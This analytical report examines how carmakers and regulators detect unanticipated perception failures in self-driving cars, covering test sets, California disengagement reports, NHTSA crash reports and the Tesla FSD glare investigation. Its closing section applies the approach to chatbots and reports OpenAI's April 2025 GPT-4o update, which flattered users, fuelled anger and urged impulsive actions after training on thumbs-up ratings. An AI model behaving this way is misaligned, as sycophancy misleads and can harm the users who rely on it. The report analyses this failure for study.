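A frozen test set is a collection of labelled clips that engineers use only to measure finished versions, never to choose training data or pick between candidates. Its main drawback is that it leaves fewer clips for training. If a developer has 24 clips of a condition and holds back half, 12 remain. Developers are also strongly tempted to use the set for other decisions, such as picking the best candidate. If 20 candidate models all fail on 9 percent of such scenes and their errors are independent, the best of them on 400 test clips would appear to fail on about 6.3 percent by luck alone. A frozen set also becomes outdated. After their night-time experiment, Haussmann and colleagues concluded that their original test set did not cover all real conditions. Developers need to keep the old set, which can show losses on ordinary driving, and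 add a new one for each new condition.

Independent labels address the blind spot that weighting cannot. Having people label everything is too expensive, so Jiang and colleagues sent them only the rarest tracks and let the offboard system label the rest. Mining about 3 percent of the remaining data improved accuracy on rare objects by 31 percent compared with relying on automatic labels. But their rareness score is computed from features inside the detector's boxes, so people never label objects the detector missed. To find missed objects, a company still needs lidar on reference cars or people who label random clips without seeing any model's output.

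Random uploads keep part of the collection outside the loop's influence, but reviewing them takes the time calculated in the previous section. For conditions that already have a name, guaranteeing a minimum number of clips per round takes less review time. If the developer in the table reserved 100 clips a round for steam, reviewers would keep finding about ten steam errors each round and would notice if a fix had failed.

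Keeping old upload triggers running takes computing power on the car. In the Tesla patent, a car runs only some of its stored classifiers at once, so each old one takes a slot that a new one could use. The classifiers also read the driving network's intermediate results, and retraining the network changes what those results mean. Engineers would have to retrain every old classifier on its original examples or keep a copy of the old network on the car.

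Running old recordings through each new release is cheap by comparison. A library of 100,000 half-minute clips holds 833 hours of driving and takes up 75 terabytes, which would cost about $1,500 a month to store at the price assumed earlier. A hundred computers working at real-time speed would process it in just over eight hours. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes Tesla as updating its tests from the clips it collects and running them before deployment. Deletion deadlines and new camera models will shrink such a library over time.

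The choice of clips in the library matters more than their number. Suppose the old and new versions of a model each fail on 1,000 of the same 100,000 clips, and 700 of those failures are shared. If engineers stored only the old version's 1,000 failures, the new version would fail on 700 of them and appear 30 percent better, although it is no better overall. The new version's other 300 failures are in clips that the old version handled correctly. To catch them, engineers have to store and label ordinary driving that no upload trigger selected.

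## What did California's disengagement reports reveal about perception failures?

Only the developer can replay a car's recordings through the software that was driving it, so outsiders depend on what companies disclose. From 2014 to 2026, the main public record of failures in test driving was the disengagement reports that companies filed with California's DMV.

### Who had to report, and what

Every company with a permit to test vehicles of Level 3 or above on public roads had to file an annual report on disengagements, in which safety drivers took control because of a technology failure or another concern. The report had to include test mileage, the number of disengagements, and the date, location and cause of each, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021).

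Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the last full year, from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). They had driven 4,498,066 miles the year before, according to the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). About 553,000 of those miles had no safety driver, so nobody could take over and reveal an object that the software had confidently missed.

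The rule did not cover private roads, other states, simulation or systems below Level 3, such as the driver-assistance systems in customers' cars. It also excluded commercial service under a deployment permit, so failures no longer appeared in the reports once a company moved its cars from testing to paid rides.

### What companies wrote

In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018) studied California's reports for September 2014 to November 2016, in which 12 companies reported 5,328 disengagements over about 1.1 million miles. Their paper includes four sample entries.

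| Company | Entry | Category the researchers assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan | "The AV didn't see the lead vehicle" | Machine learning: recognition |
| Nissan | "Software module froze" | Computing system: software |
| Waymo | "Disengage for a recklessly behaving road user" | Machine learning: environment |
| Volkswagen | "Takeover-Request — watchdog error" | Computing system |

A watchdog is a timer that raises an alarm when a program stops responding, so the Volkswagen entry is fairly precise, but about a fault unrelated to perception. The first Nissan entry describes a perception failure and names the missed object. To name the triggering condition, though, an engineer would also need the light, the distance and the appearance of the vehicle ahead. The Waymo entry gives only the month, and it does not show whether the car detected the reckless road user late, on time or not at all.

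The DMV did not prescribe a data format or standard terms for causes, so each company chose its own. Nobody seems to have checked the entries closely either. Volkswagen reported that one driver took nearly four hours to react, which Banerjee and colleagues suspect is a mistake.

### How much of it was perception?

Causes were reported as free text, so researchers had to sort them into categories. Banerjee and colleagues built a dictionary of phrases from the reports, and a program gave each entry the label with which it shared the most keywords. They attributed 44 percent of all disengagements to perception, 20 percent to planning and control, and 33.6 percent to the computing system. The first two categories add up to the paper's best-known figure, that machine learning caused 64 percent of disengagements.

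The breakdown by company is less uniform. The counts in the second column come from adding up the two reporting years.

| Company | Disengagements | Perception | Planning and control | Computing system | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 572 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 0 |
| Waymo | 464 | 53% | 10% | 36% | 0 |
| Volkswagen | 260 | 3% | 0 | 83% | 14% |
| Tesla | 182 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 98% |
| Nissan | 135 | 50% | 36% | 14% | 0 |

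(The paper's text describes Waymo's failures as mostly system faults, which contradicts its own table.)

The published breakdown by cause leaves out Mercedes-Benz, Bosch and GM Cruise, which reported 3,711 of the 5,328 disengagements. Banerjee and colleagues also leave out Tesla, whose entries they could not classify. Weighting the other four companies by their disengagements gives 43 percent for perception, 22 percent for planning and control and 33 percent for the computing system, very close to the published shares. Those shares therefore seem to describe about 1,430 disengagements, or 27 percent of the total.

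All of Volkswagen's disengagements were automatic, meaning that the software gave up control by itself, while drivers started about half of Waymo's. Software doesn't give up control when it confidently misses something, so such failures could hardly appear in Volkswagen's report. Its 3 percent therefore doesn't show that its cars had better perception.

The share of failures attributed to perception depends as much on researchers' coding rules as on companies' reporting habits. Banerjee and colleagues counted undetected cyclists and construction zones as perception failures. They also counted weather such as rain and sun glare, because the car has to interpret its surroundings from sensor data. The reckless road user in the Waymo entry probably falls under perception too under these rules. A researcher who counted only entries that describe a missed or misread object would get a smaller share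 from the same reports.

Researchers can code similar disengagements very differently. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* matched reports from 2015 to 2019 with crash records and found 41 disengagements that were involved in a crash. It attributed none of them to perception, hardware or software, and treated reckless road users as a separate cause. Banerjee and colleagues examined two Waymo crashes whose reports cited reckless road users, and blamed both on learned perception that did not keep up with the traffic. In one, the car stopped before a right turn, then edged forward to get a better view. The driver behind thought it was going and hit it. That account doesn't show that the car misperceived anything, so the claim that perception was at fault looks too strong. But attributing none of the 41 disengagements to perception may be too lenient, since that coding relied only on the companies'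 own descriptions.

Other studies used different categories. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2024 review and analysis of the reports, cites work that named perception, localisation, mapping, planning and control together as the primary causes, which covers almost all of the driving software. It also cites an analysis of the 2017 to 2021 data whose categories were human error, system failure, surrounding vehicles and the roadway. A missed trailer could count as either system failure or surrounding vehicles. The unit of counting also varies. *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023) describes 621 disengagement reports from 2014 to 2018, although companies had already recorded more than 5,000 disengagements by late 2016. It suggests that regulators define standard terms, including perception error.

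*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that nobody can identify the underlying cause of a failure from the DMV data, although a developer with access to the logs could. That seems right. The reports show that perception failures were common in the test cars of the mid-2010s, and they occasionally name an object the car missed. They are not detailed enough to calculate the precise share of disengagements that perception failures caused, and the published analyses did not produce a list of triggering conditions.

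### Why miles per disengagement misleads

Journalists and campaigners mostly ignored the causes of disengagements and calculated miles per disengagement. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, a release from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, did this for the last full year. The release also attacks Uber's ballot measure on liability. Uber plans a robotaxi service with the autonomous vehicle company Nuro.

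| Company | Miles in 2025 | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,708 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

In 2024, Nuro had reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles, or one every 2,044 miles. Its rate per mile then roughly tripled. If disengagements are independent, the 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two rates is 2.5 to 4, so chance alone does not explain the increase. But the figures don't show whether the software got worse. Nuro was preparing for the robotaxi service, and it may have tested on harder streets, with different vehicles or with more cautious drivers.

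A change of roads is enough to produce such a fall. Suppose a company drives 200,000 test miles a year, and its software improves by a quarter on every kind of road:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per disengagement on motorways | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| Miles per disengagement in city centres | 500 | 625 |
| Share of miles in city centres | 10% | 50% |
| Disengagements | 58 | 168 |
| Overall miles per disengagement | 3,448 | 1,190 |

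The overall figure falls by 65 percent, about as much as Nuro's did, because the company moved its testing to where it had more to learn. A company could improve its figure by moving its testing to where it had less to learn.

Drivers also affect the figure. Banerjee and colleagues found that test drivers reacted slightly more slowly as a company's miles added up, with a correlation of 0.19 at Waymo and 0.11 at Mercedes-Benz. Both correlations are weak, but less watchful drivers take over less often, which raises the figure even if the software hasn't changed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* adds that a developer may change the threshold at which the software gives up control, and the technology itself may change within a year.

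Consumer Watchdog's claim that Nuro could not go 700 miles without human intervention also treats an average as a maximum. If disengagements occurred at random at Nuro's rate, about a third of the stretches between them would be longer than 700 miles. The comparison between companies is even weaker, because the three companies did not drive the same streets and Zoox's figure rests on only 20 events. That count is compatible with an average of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles between disengagements. The DMV warned in both of its annual releases that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies. In an earlier post, *Look What's Making Self-Driving Cars Freak Out*, Consumer Watchdog had quoted a similar warning from a *Car and Driver* writer, who called the reports "far from a perfect measure" of a company's competence.

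The figure is also weak evidence about the driving most passengers experience. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week across the country, so the test miles it reported for the year equal less than two weeks of that driving.

### Why the DMV ended the reports

The California DMV published a draft of new rules in April 2025 and revised it twice after public comments. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding disengagement reporting. Companies argued that disengagements had the least direct connection to safety of the measures under discussion, because test drivers often take over for discretionary or routine reasons. The DMV accepted this and dropped the reports altogether, writing that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

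As explained above, the companies were right about the rate, and many takeovers have nothing to do with perception. But the DMV's account of the old rule is doubtful. Its statement says companies had to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones, while its own release of February 2026 describes a narrower set of takeovers, those "due to a technology failure or other concern". Companies also seem to have left most routine takeovers out of their reports. In 2019, Waymo's operators around Phoenix took over at least once every 210 miles, while the lowest rate that *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives for California that year is 76 disengagements per million miles, or one every 13,000 miles. The two figures come from different states and perhaps different companies, but different roads are unlikely to explain a sixtyfold gap.

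The industry's argument also does not apply to the written descriptions. An entry such as Nissan's is useful no matter how many routine takeovers are reported alongside it. The DMV could have kept the descriptions, required standard terms for causes and stopped publishing totals that invite comparison.

### What replaced them

The DMV adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026, as it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The final text, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, sets these duties for companies that test:

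| Report | What a company must report | What it must say about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over in response to a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably | A plain-language description, using categories such as software, hardware, weather or other road users |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a travel lane, cannot continue, and a person has to retrieve or drive it | Nothing |
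| Hard braking | The system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses 3 m/s or more, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or higher | The type of object the system perceived, its distance and the closing speed |
| Miles | Each vehicle's miles in autonomous mode | Not applicable |
| Crashes | The report that the company files with the federal regulator | As on the federal form |

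The first item is formally called a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", a term based on SAE's definitions. Companies must report these failures even if a counterfactual simulation predicts that nothing would have happened. According to the February release, the DMV also planned to collect system failures, immobilisations and miles from commercial service, which the old reports never covered.

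California's hard-braking threshold leaves out much of what engineers would call hard braking. The Google study of road segments counted any deceleration above 3 m/s². Half a second of braking at just over 5 m/s² reduces speed by only about 2.5 m/s, which is too little to count under the California rule, so braking at that strength has to last about 0.6 seconds. The DMV narrowed the definition after companies argued that a lower threshold would make sensible, cautious braking look dangerous.

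All of these duties except crash reporting began 120 days after the rules took effect, or on 26 August 2026 if counted from the day of adoption. Companies then report monthly instead of yearly. Since the last published disengagement reports end on 30 November 2025, the public record of test drivers' takeovers probably has a gap of almost nine months. The rules may change again. According to the law firm Covington, the Teamsters union in California has vowed legal action, and state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

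### Will the new data show more perception failures?

The backlit trailer and the steaming manhole from earlier sections illustrate what each reporting system would record. In these invented cases, a safety driver is on board a test car.

| Event | Old reports | New reports |
|---|---|---|
| The car never detects the trailer, and the driver brakes | A disengagement with a description | A system failure, if the company counts the miss as a malfunction |
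| The car detects the trailer at 60 metres and just stops in time | Nothing | Hard braking for a vehicle at 60 metres, closing at 25 m/s |
| The car brakes hard for a phantom obstacle on a 45 mph road | Nothing, unless the driver takes over | Hard braking |
| The car brakes hard for steam on a 25 mph street | Nothing, unless the driver takes over | Nothing |
| The car misses the trailer on the hard shoulder | Nothing | Nothing |

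The first row matters most for unknown triggering conditions, and the new rules are weakest there. They define a system failure as a malfunction, so a company that follows ISO's vocabulary could argue that a missed trailer is a functional insufficiency, which it need not report. The DMV may intend a wider reading, since the definition also covers situations where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited" and the listed causes include weather. But perception is not a listed cause, and a company could file the miss under software or weather.

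The hard-braking reports should reveal more than the old disengagement reports about late detections and phantom obstacles. A car closing at 25 m/s (56 mph) on a trailer it detects at 150 metres can stop with braking of about 2.5 m/s², so a hard-braking report of a vehicle 60 metres away at the same closing speed suggests that something went wrong before the braking began. If the speed limit at the reported coordinates is close to 25 m/s, the object was probably almost stationary, which rules out most cars that cut in. A lorry could still have blocked the view until the last moment.

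Each braking report also gives the time and the place to within about 11 metres. An analyst can use these to calculate the sun's height and test whether cars brake for "no recognized object" more often when the sun is low. Repeated events at one spot may indicate a cause beside the road. Sudden stops also endanger the people behind. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), one analysis of public crash reports found that the most representative pattern was an automated vehicle that stopped suddenly and was hit by another vehicle.

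The object field records what the software perceived, so if the software mistook a shadow for a car, the report will list a car, and only the recording can show the mistake. An earlier draft would have required companies to describe every factor that contributed to a braking event and what they did about it. The DMV removed this requirement after companies objected to the manual work, so the new data contain many more events with less explanation of each.

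The DMV can get that explanation itself by asking a company for up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before a system failure, including camera footage that shows which objects the software was tracking. That footage would show whether the software was tracking the trailer. But the DMV has to request each clip, and companies can withhold trade secrets from the public version. Outsiders will probably learn more from the new reports about late and phantom detections than about objects that test cars missed completely.

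## What do US federal crash reports reveal about perception failures?

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01, introduced in 2021, applies nationwide. Unlike California's rules for automated driving systems, it also covers customers' cars with Level 2 driver assistance, but companies report only crashes under it. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

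### Which crashes companies must report

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it. There were 106 of them in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), including carmakers, software developers and robotaxi operators. Drivers don't have to report anything. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash had one of these outcomes:

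| Outcome | Level 2 | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | No report | Within five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Smaller damage, if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
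| Smaller damage, if another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

These criteria capture missed objects better than phantom ones. A car that fails to detect a stopped trailer at speed will probably hit it hard enough to deploy an air bag. A car that brakes for a plume of steam is more likely to be bumped lightly from behind. Manufacturers of Level 2 systems don't have to report that bump, and neither do robotaxi operators if the damage is small. NHTSA set the limits this way to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car.

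The 30-second rule allows for the handover between car and driver, and for drivers who are unsure whether they or the car is in control. If a driver takes over in heavy spray and crashes eight seconds later, the company must report it. Tesla's own safety statistics would omit that crash because they count only crashes within five seconds of FSD use, according to a June 2026 letter to NHTSA from Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The longer window also includes crashes unrelated to the system, such as when a driver switches it off at an exit and hits a barrier 20 seconds later.

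NHTSA expects about 3,700 initial reports a year on Level 2 crashes and 5,400 on automated driving systems. Level 2 systems are in millions of cars and automated driving systems are in far fewer, so the totals reflect the reporting criteria more than the technology.

### Is the order permanent?

The order lasts until April 2028, three years after it was issued. NHTSA also needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect the reports. The previous approval was for three years from 6 March 2023, and in May 2026 NHTSA asked for a "reinstatement". It is unclear whether OMB has granted it. Companies don't have to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid OMB number, so a lapse could weaken the order. NHTSA's public files contain reports up to 15 May 2026, which suggests that companies kept reporting after the three years ran out.

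NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The law firm Sidley noted that the proposal might widen the reporting duties. NHTSA had probably not published the proposal by 19 November 2026, since Legal 500's round-up of that date, *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), covers new proposals on tyres and vehicle lighting but mentions none on crash reports.

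### Reading a report for signs of a perception failure

NHTSA publishes the reports on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page. The page's list of what the reports contain doesn't include a record of what the software detected, so an analyst has to infer a perception failure from other fields.

| Field | What it may suggest | Why it doesn't settle the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Object struck | The software missed this object | It may have detected the object and braked too late |
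| Movement before the crash | A car that drove straight on may have detected nothing | A planning error can look the same |
| Damage | Rear damage may follow a stop for a phantom obstacle | Drivers also run into cars that stop for good reasons |
| Road type and surface | A wet road hints at rain or spray | The road surface gives no sign of glare |
| Inside the operational design domain? | "Yes" points to a failure in conditions the system was designed for | The company can ask NHTSA to withhold the answer |
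| Software version | Crashes may cluster after a release | The company can ask NHTSA to withhold it |
| Data availability | Recordings may exist that NHTSA can request | The recordings are not part of the report |
| Narrative | It could name the object, the light and the car's response | The company chooses what to write and can ask NHTSA to withhold it |

A report on the backlit trailer crash might list a collision with a lorry, a car moving straight ahead, front damage and a dry road. The entries would be the same if the car had detected the trailer at 100 metres and planned badly. The public files also give only the month of each crash, so it is hard to look up the weather or calculate the sun's position.

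The narrative could distinguish the two cases, but companies don't have to investigate the cause. They must report what they know at the deadline and update the report if they learn something materially new. NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours, including one hour of an engineer's time, which is probably too little to replay a recording and trace the error.

Some commenters asked NHTSA to collect more detail, including finer categories for the operational design domain, which would have come closest to naming triggering conditions. In *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, written for the small company Robo Shepherd, Marsh (2026) asked for standard definitions, categories and metrics. NHTSA kept the form as it was, arguing that it can request details when it investigates, but outside researchers have no such power.

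### What the public files leave out

Companies can claim that the software version, the operational design domain answer and the narrative are confidential. NHTSA still receives them but withholds them from the public unless its chief counsel rejects the claim. The senators' letter, citing Koopman, says Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts crash details this way. Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" count as confidential. Its case is strongest for the narrative, since a company can describe what its car hit and the lighting at the time without revealing how the software works.

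Redaction also makes it harder to code causes from the reports, as researchers did with California's disengagements. Suppose 60 percent of the narratives are redacted and coders find a perception failure in 10 percent of the rest. The share among all crashes could then be anywhere from 4 to 64 percent. Coders could narrow the range by assuming that the redacted crashes resemble the others, but that assumption is doubtful because one company may account for most of the redactions.

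Duplicates are a smaller problem. Each update adds a new version of a report, and two companies may report the same crash if they have different information. NHTSA supplies an identifier that links reports of the same incident, but it can be wrong or missing if a company enters the vehicle's identification number incorrectly. Duplicates hardly affect a count of thousands of crashes, but a single duplicate in a cluster of four reported crashes in glare makes up a quarter of the evidence.

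The largest distortion comes from differences in telematics, the equipment through which a car sends data to its manufacturer. A company has to report only crashes it has notice of, whether from the car, a customer, a lawsuit or the news. Some manufacturers receive crash data almost immediately, while others learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them.

Consumer Reports, citing an NTSB investigation, describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash data.

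Suppose two manufacturers each have 200 reportable crashes a year, ten of them in glare. The first learns of 90 percent of its crashes and reports 180, including about nine in glare. The second learns of 10 percent and reports 20, including perhaps one in glare. A regulator could notice the glare problem at the first company but not at the second. Consumer Reports proposes requiring any manufacturer that can receive data from its cars to look for crashes. This would remove the current incentive to collect less crash data and so have fewer crashes to report.

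Tesla's totals show the same effect. By late 2024 it had reported more than 1,500 crashes and 40 of the 45 fatal ones, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, which summarises a Reuters report. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Reuters that Tesla had more cars with such systems on the road and collected more real-time data than other companies. Tesla's reported complaint that the figures could mislead consumers is therefore fair for comparisons between companies. But it is a poor argument for abolishing the reports, as Donald Trump's transition team recommended, because they can still reveal a cluster of similar crashes within one company.

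Analysts also can't calculate crash rates from the files, because companies don't have to report how many cars they have or how far those cars drive. NHTSA says the order is an early-warning system and not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Even with total mileage, an analyst couldn't tell whether a car crashes unusually often under a triggering condition such as low sun without knowing how many miles it drove in that condition with the system engaged.

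### Tesla's crashes in poor visibility

In October 2024, NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 after receiving crash reports under the order. The investigation began with four crashes in which Tesla's FSD was in use on roads with reduced visibility. FSD has relied on cameras alone since Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021. At that time, Tesla introduced a degradation detection system meant to recognise when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver.

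*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, that NHTSA had identified when it closed this first stage in March 2026. It gives the manufacturer as the source for two and reports under the order or the media as the source for seven, and it includes seven report numbers. The investigation also added information that was missing from the reports.

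| Question | Crash reports | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a pattern? | Four crashes in poor visibility, enough to open a case | More crashes in similar conditions, found in Tesla's answers |
| Did FSD detect the vehicle ahead? | No field for this | In each of the additional crashes, it lost track of the vehicle or never detected it |
| Did the car warn the driver? | No field for this | In the crashes reviewed, not until immediately before the crash, if at all |
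| Would Tesla's update have helped? | No information | Perhaps in three of the nine crashes, by Tesla's own analysis |

This is the closest real case to the invented trailer example. Glare or airborne obscurants, such as fog or dust, degraded the camera image. At least two weaknesses then combined, because FSD didn't keep track of the vehicle ahead and the software that should have noticed the poor image didn't warn the driver in time. A radar might have detected some of these vehicles.

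Tesla reported the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, about seven months after it happened on 28 November 2023, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. The reporting deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, and NHTSA doesn't give that date, so the delay doesn't show that Tesla broke the rules. The timing suggests that the report and the update were connected, but the reporting duty need not have caused the update, because Tesla's engineers may have started both after examining the same recording.

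The nine crashes are a minimum. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA thinks this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. If a company with unusually good telematics can't reliably find its own crashes, its count of perception errors that caused no harm is probably even less complete.

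NHTSA then upgraded the case to a more detailed engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million. In the document that opened the analysis, NHTSA raises concerns about both the original detection system and the updated one. Tesla had said publicly in April 2025 that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" removes the effect of glare on its cameras. But NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

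The agency will also analyse six more recent crashes that companies reported under the order. These reports may help test a fix as well as reveal a problem. To test the fix, NHTSA needs to know which software each car was running and how far cars with each version drove in poor visibility, because six crashes could mean either that the fix failed or that far more people were using FSD.

### The argument over near misses

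Several commenters wanted NHTSA to collect reports on more than crashes. NHTSA replied that reports on near misses or successful automatic interventions would increase the burden on industry. It added that even crashes with minor damage are less likely to provide useful information than those already reported.

The burden argument is sound for individual written reports. In the earlier example, a fleet of a million cars braked hard 90,000 times a day. At two hours per report, reporting those events would take 180,000 hours a day, over nine times what NHTSA expects the whole industry to spend on crash reports in a year. The argument is much weaker for data that software can compile automatically, such as California's new hard-braking reports.

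The senators want NHTSA to collect mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, as well as non-crash incidents such as sudden stops and traffic violations. They cite former Tesla data labellers who told Reuters they had seen clips of cars nearly striking children. These accounts include no counts or causes, so they can't show how often FSD fails to detect a child. But if they are accurate, Tesla had recordings of near misses, which the federal files exclude.

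Industry pressed for lighter reporting requirements. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association, raised concerns about the definitions of "crash" and "notice" and about NHTSA's estimate of the work involved. It also asked for five business days instead of five calendar days to file the urgent reports. Another proposal would have dropped Level 2 systems altogether. NHTSA rejected it because Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations, and the Tesla case supports that reasoning.

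### Emergency scenes

A condition can endanger people repeatedly without producing many crash reports. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), the agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

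If a car stops in front of an ambulance and delays treatment without hitting anything, its operator has no crash to report. Most of the school bus violations also involved no crash. Bus cameras revealed those violations, and first responders can reveal similar failures at emergency scenes.

The published descriptions don't show how many of these incidents were perception failures rather than planning errors. To tell the two apart, NHTSA would have to obtain the cars' recordings, as it obtained Tesla's analysis. Flashing lights and cones are known conditions, but developers may not have anticipated some combinations, such as smoke that hides the cones or a fire hose across the only open lane.

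Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* reports that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, is prepared to use the agency's enforcement powers if the interference continues. NHTSA is also developing rules on how autonomous vehicles must behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). These rules are separate from the plan to make crash reporting permanent.

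### Reporting in the EU and under UN rules

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA looks for defects afterwards. In the EU, an authority approves a vehicle type before sale, and the rules link reporting to that approval. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, requires manufacturers to report safety-relevant occurrences in service. These can include events without a collision, such as a car operating outside its operational design domain, so the duty is broader in this respect than NHTSA's. UN Regulation No. 171 also requires monitoring and reporting for driver assistance systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. The UN's vehicle regulation forum has drafted a global technical regulation for automated driving systems, and in 2026 NHTSA asked for public comments on how it might relate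 to future American rules.

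## Can the same approach find unanticipated failures of language models?

A carmaker may first hear of a failure from a crash report or a television station. A company that runs a chatbot has the whole conversation from the start, because the language model usually runs on the company's own servers. The search for unanticipated failures is otherwise similar, and each step of the vehicle pipeline has a rough counterpart for language models. The table also covers agents, which are language models that take actions, such as editing files or issuing refunds.

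| Vehicles | Chatbots and agents |
|---|---|
| Sensor recording | Log of the conversation and of any tools the model used |
| Takeover | The user corrects the reply, asks again, presses thumbs-down or leaves |
| Upload trigger | A small classifier that picks conversations for closer review |
| Offboard label | A grade from a stronger model that reads the log afterwards |
| Shadow mode | A newer model answers old messages, and no user sees its replies |

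OpenAI's counterpart to the upload trigger is LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most useful for evaluating a model's safety. A wrong choice matters less than it does on a car, because the rejected conversations stay in the log for as long as OpenAI keeps it, and a better classifier can search them later.

### Where the comparison fails

A trailer is either in the lane or not, and a lidar can often show which. Some chatbot errors are as clear-cut, such as a wrong sum or code that doesn't run. But no instrument measures whether a reply flattered the user too much or whether its advice to leave a job was sound. People or other models have to judge that, and they may disagree or make the same mistake.

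Users are also less able than drivers to notice an error. A driver can see the road, but people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so an invented date looks the same to them as a correct one. An abandoned chat is even harder to interpret than a takeover, because people also leave when they have what they wanted.

Finally, a general chatbot has no operational design domain. BMW could limit its system to motorway traffic jams, but people use a chatbot for whatever they like. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) sorted a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, into thousands of groups of tasks, including dream interpretation and running fantasy role-playing games. A developer can't work out what share of possible uses its tests cover.

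### How good ratings hid a worse model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

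The company rolled the update out on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others concerned the model's memory of users and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. If so, the failure came from a combination of factors, as with the low sun and the white trailer.

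| Check before release | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | No release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measures did not track sycophancy in enough detail |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off | The company gave more weight to the trial |

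Takeovers are a noisy signal, but drivers don't reward a car for missing a trailer, whereas users can reward a chatbot for a bad reply. Suppose 10,000 people try each of two versions of a chatbot, and 100 of them describe a reckless plan. The old version questions the plan, and 50 of the 100 approve of the reply. The new version praises it, and 80 approve. If 80 percent of the other users approve of either version, the harmful replies raise overall approval from 79.7 to 80 percent, and collecting more ratings would only confirm the increase.

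OpenAI also used ratings both as a reward in training and as a measure in the trial, so the trial was unlikely to reveal whether the ratings were misleading. In its first statement, reposted on its user forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

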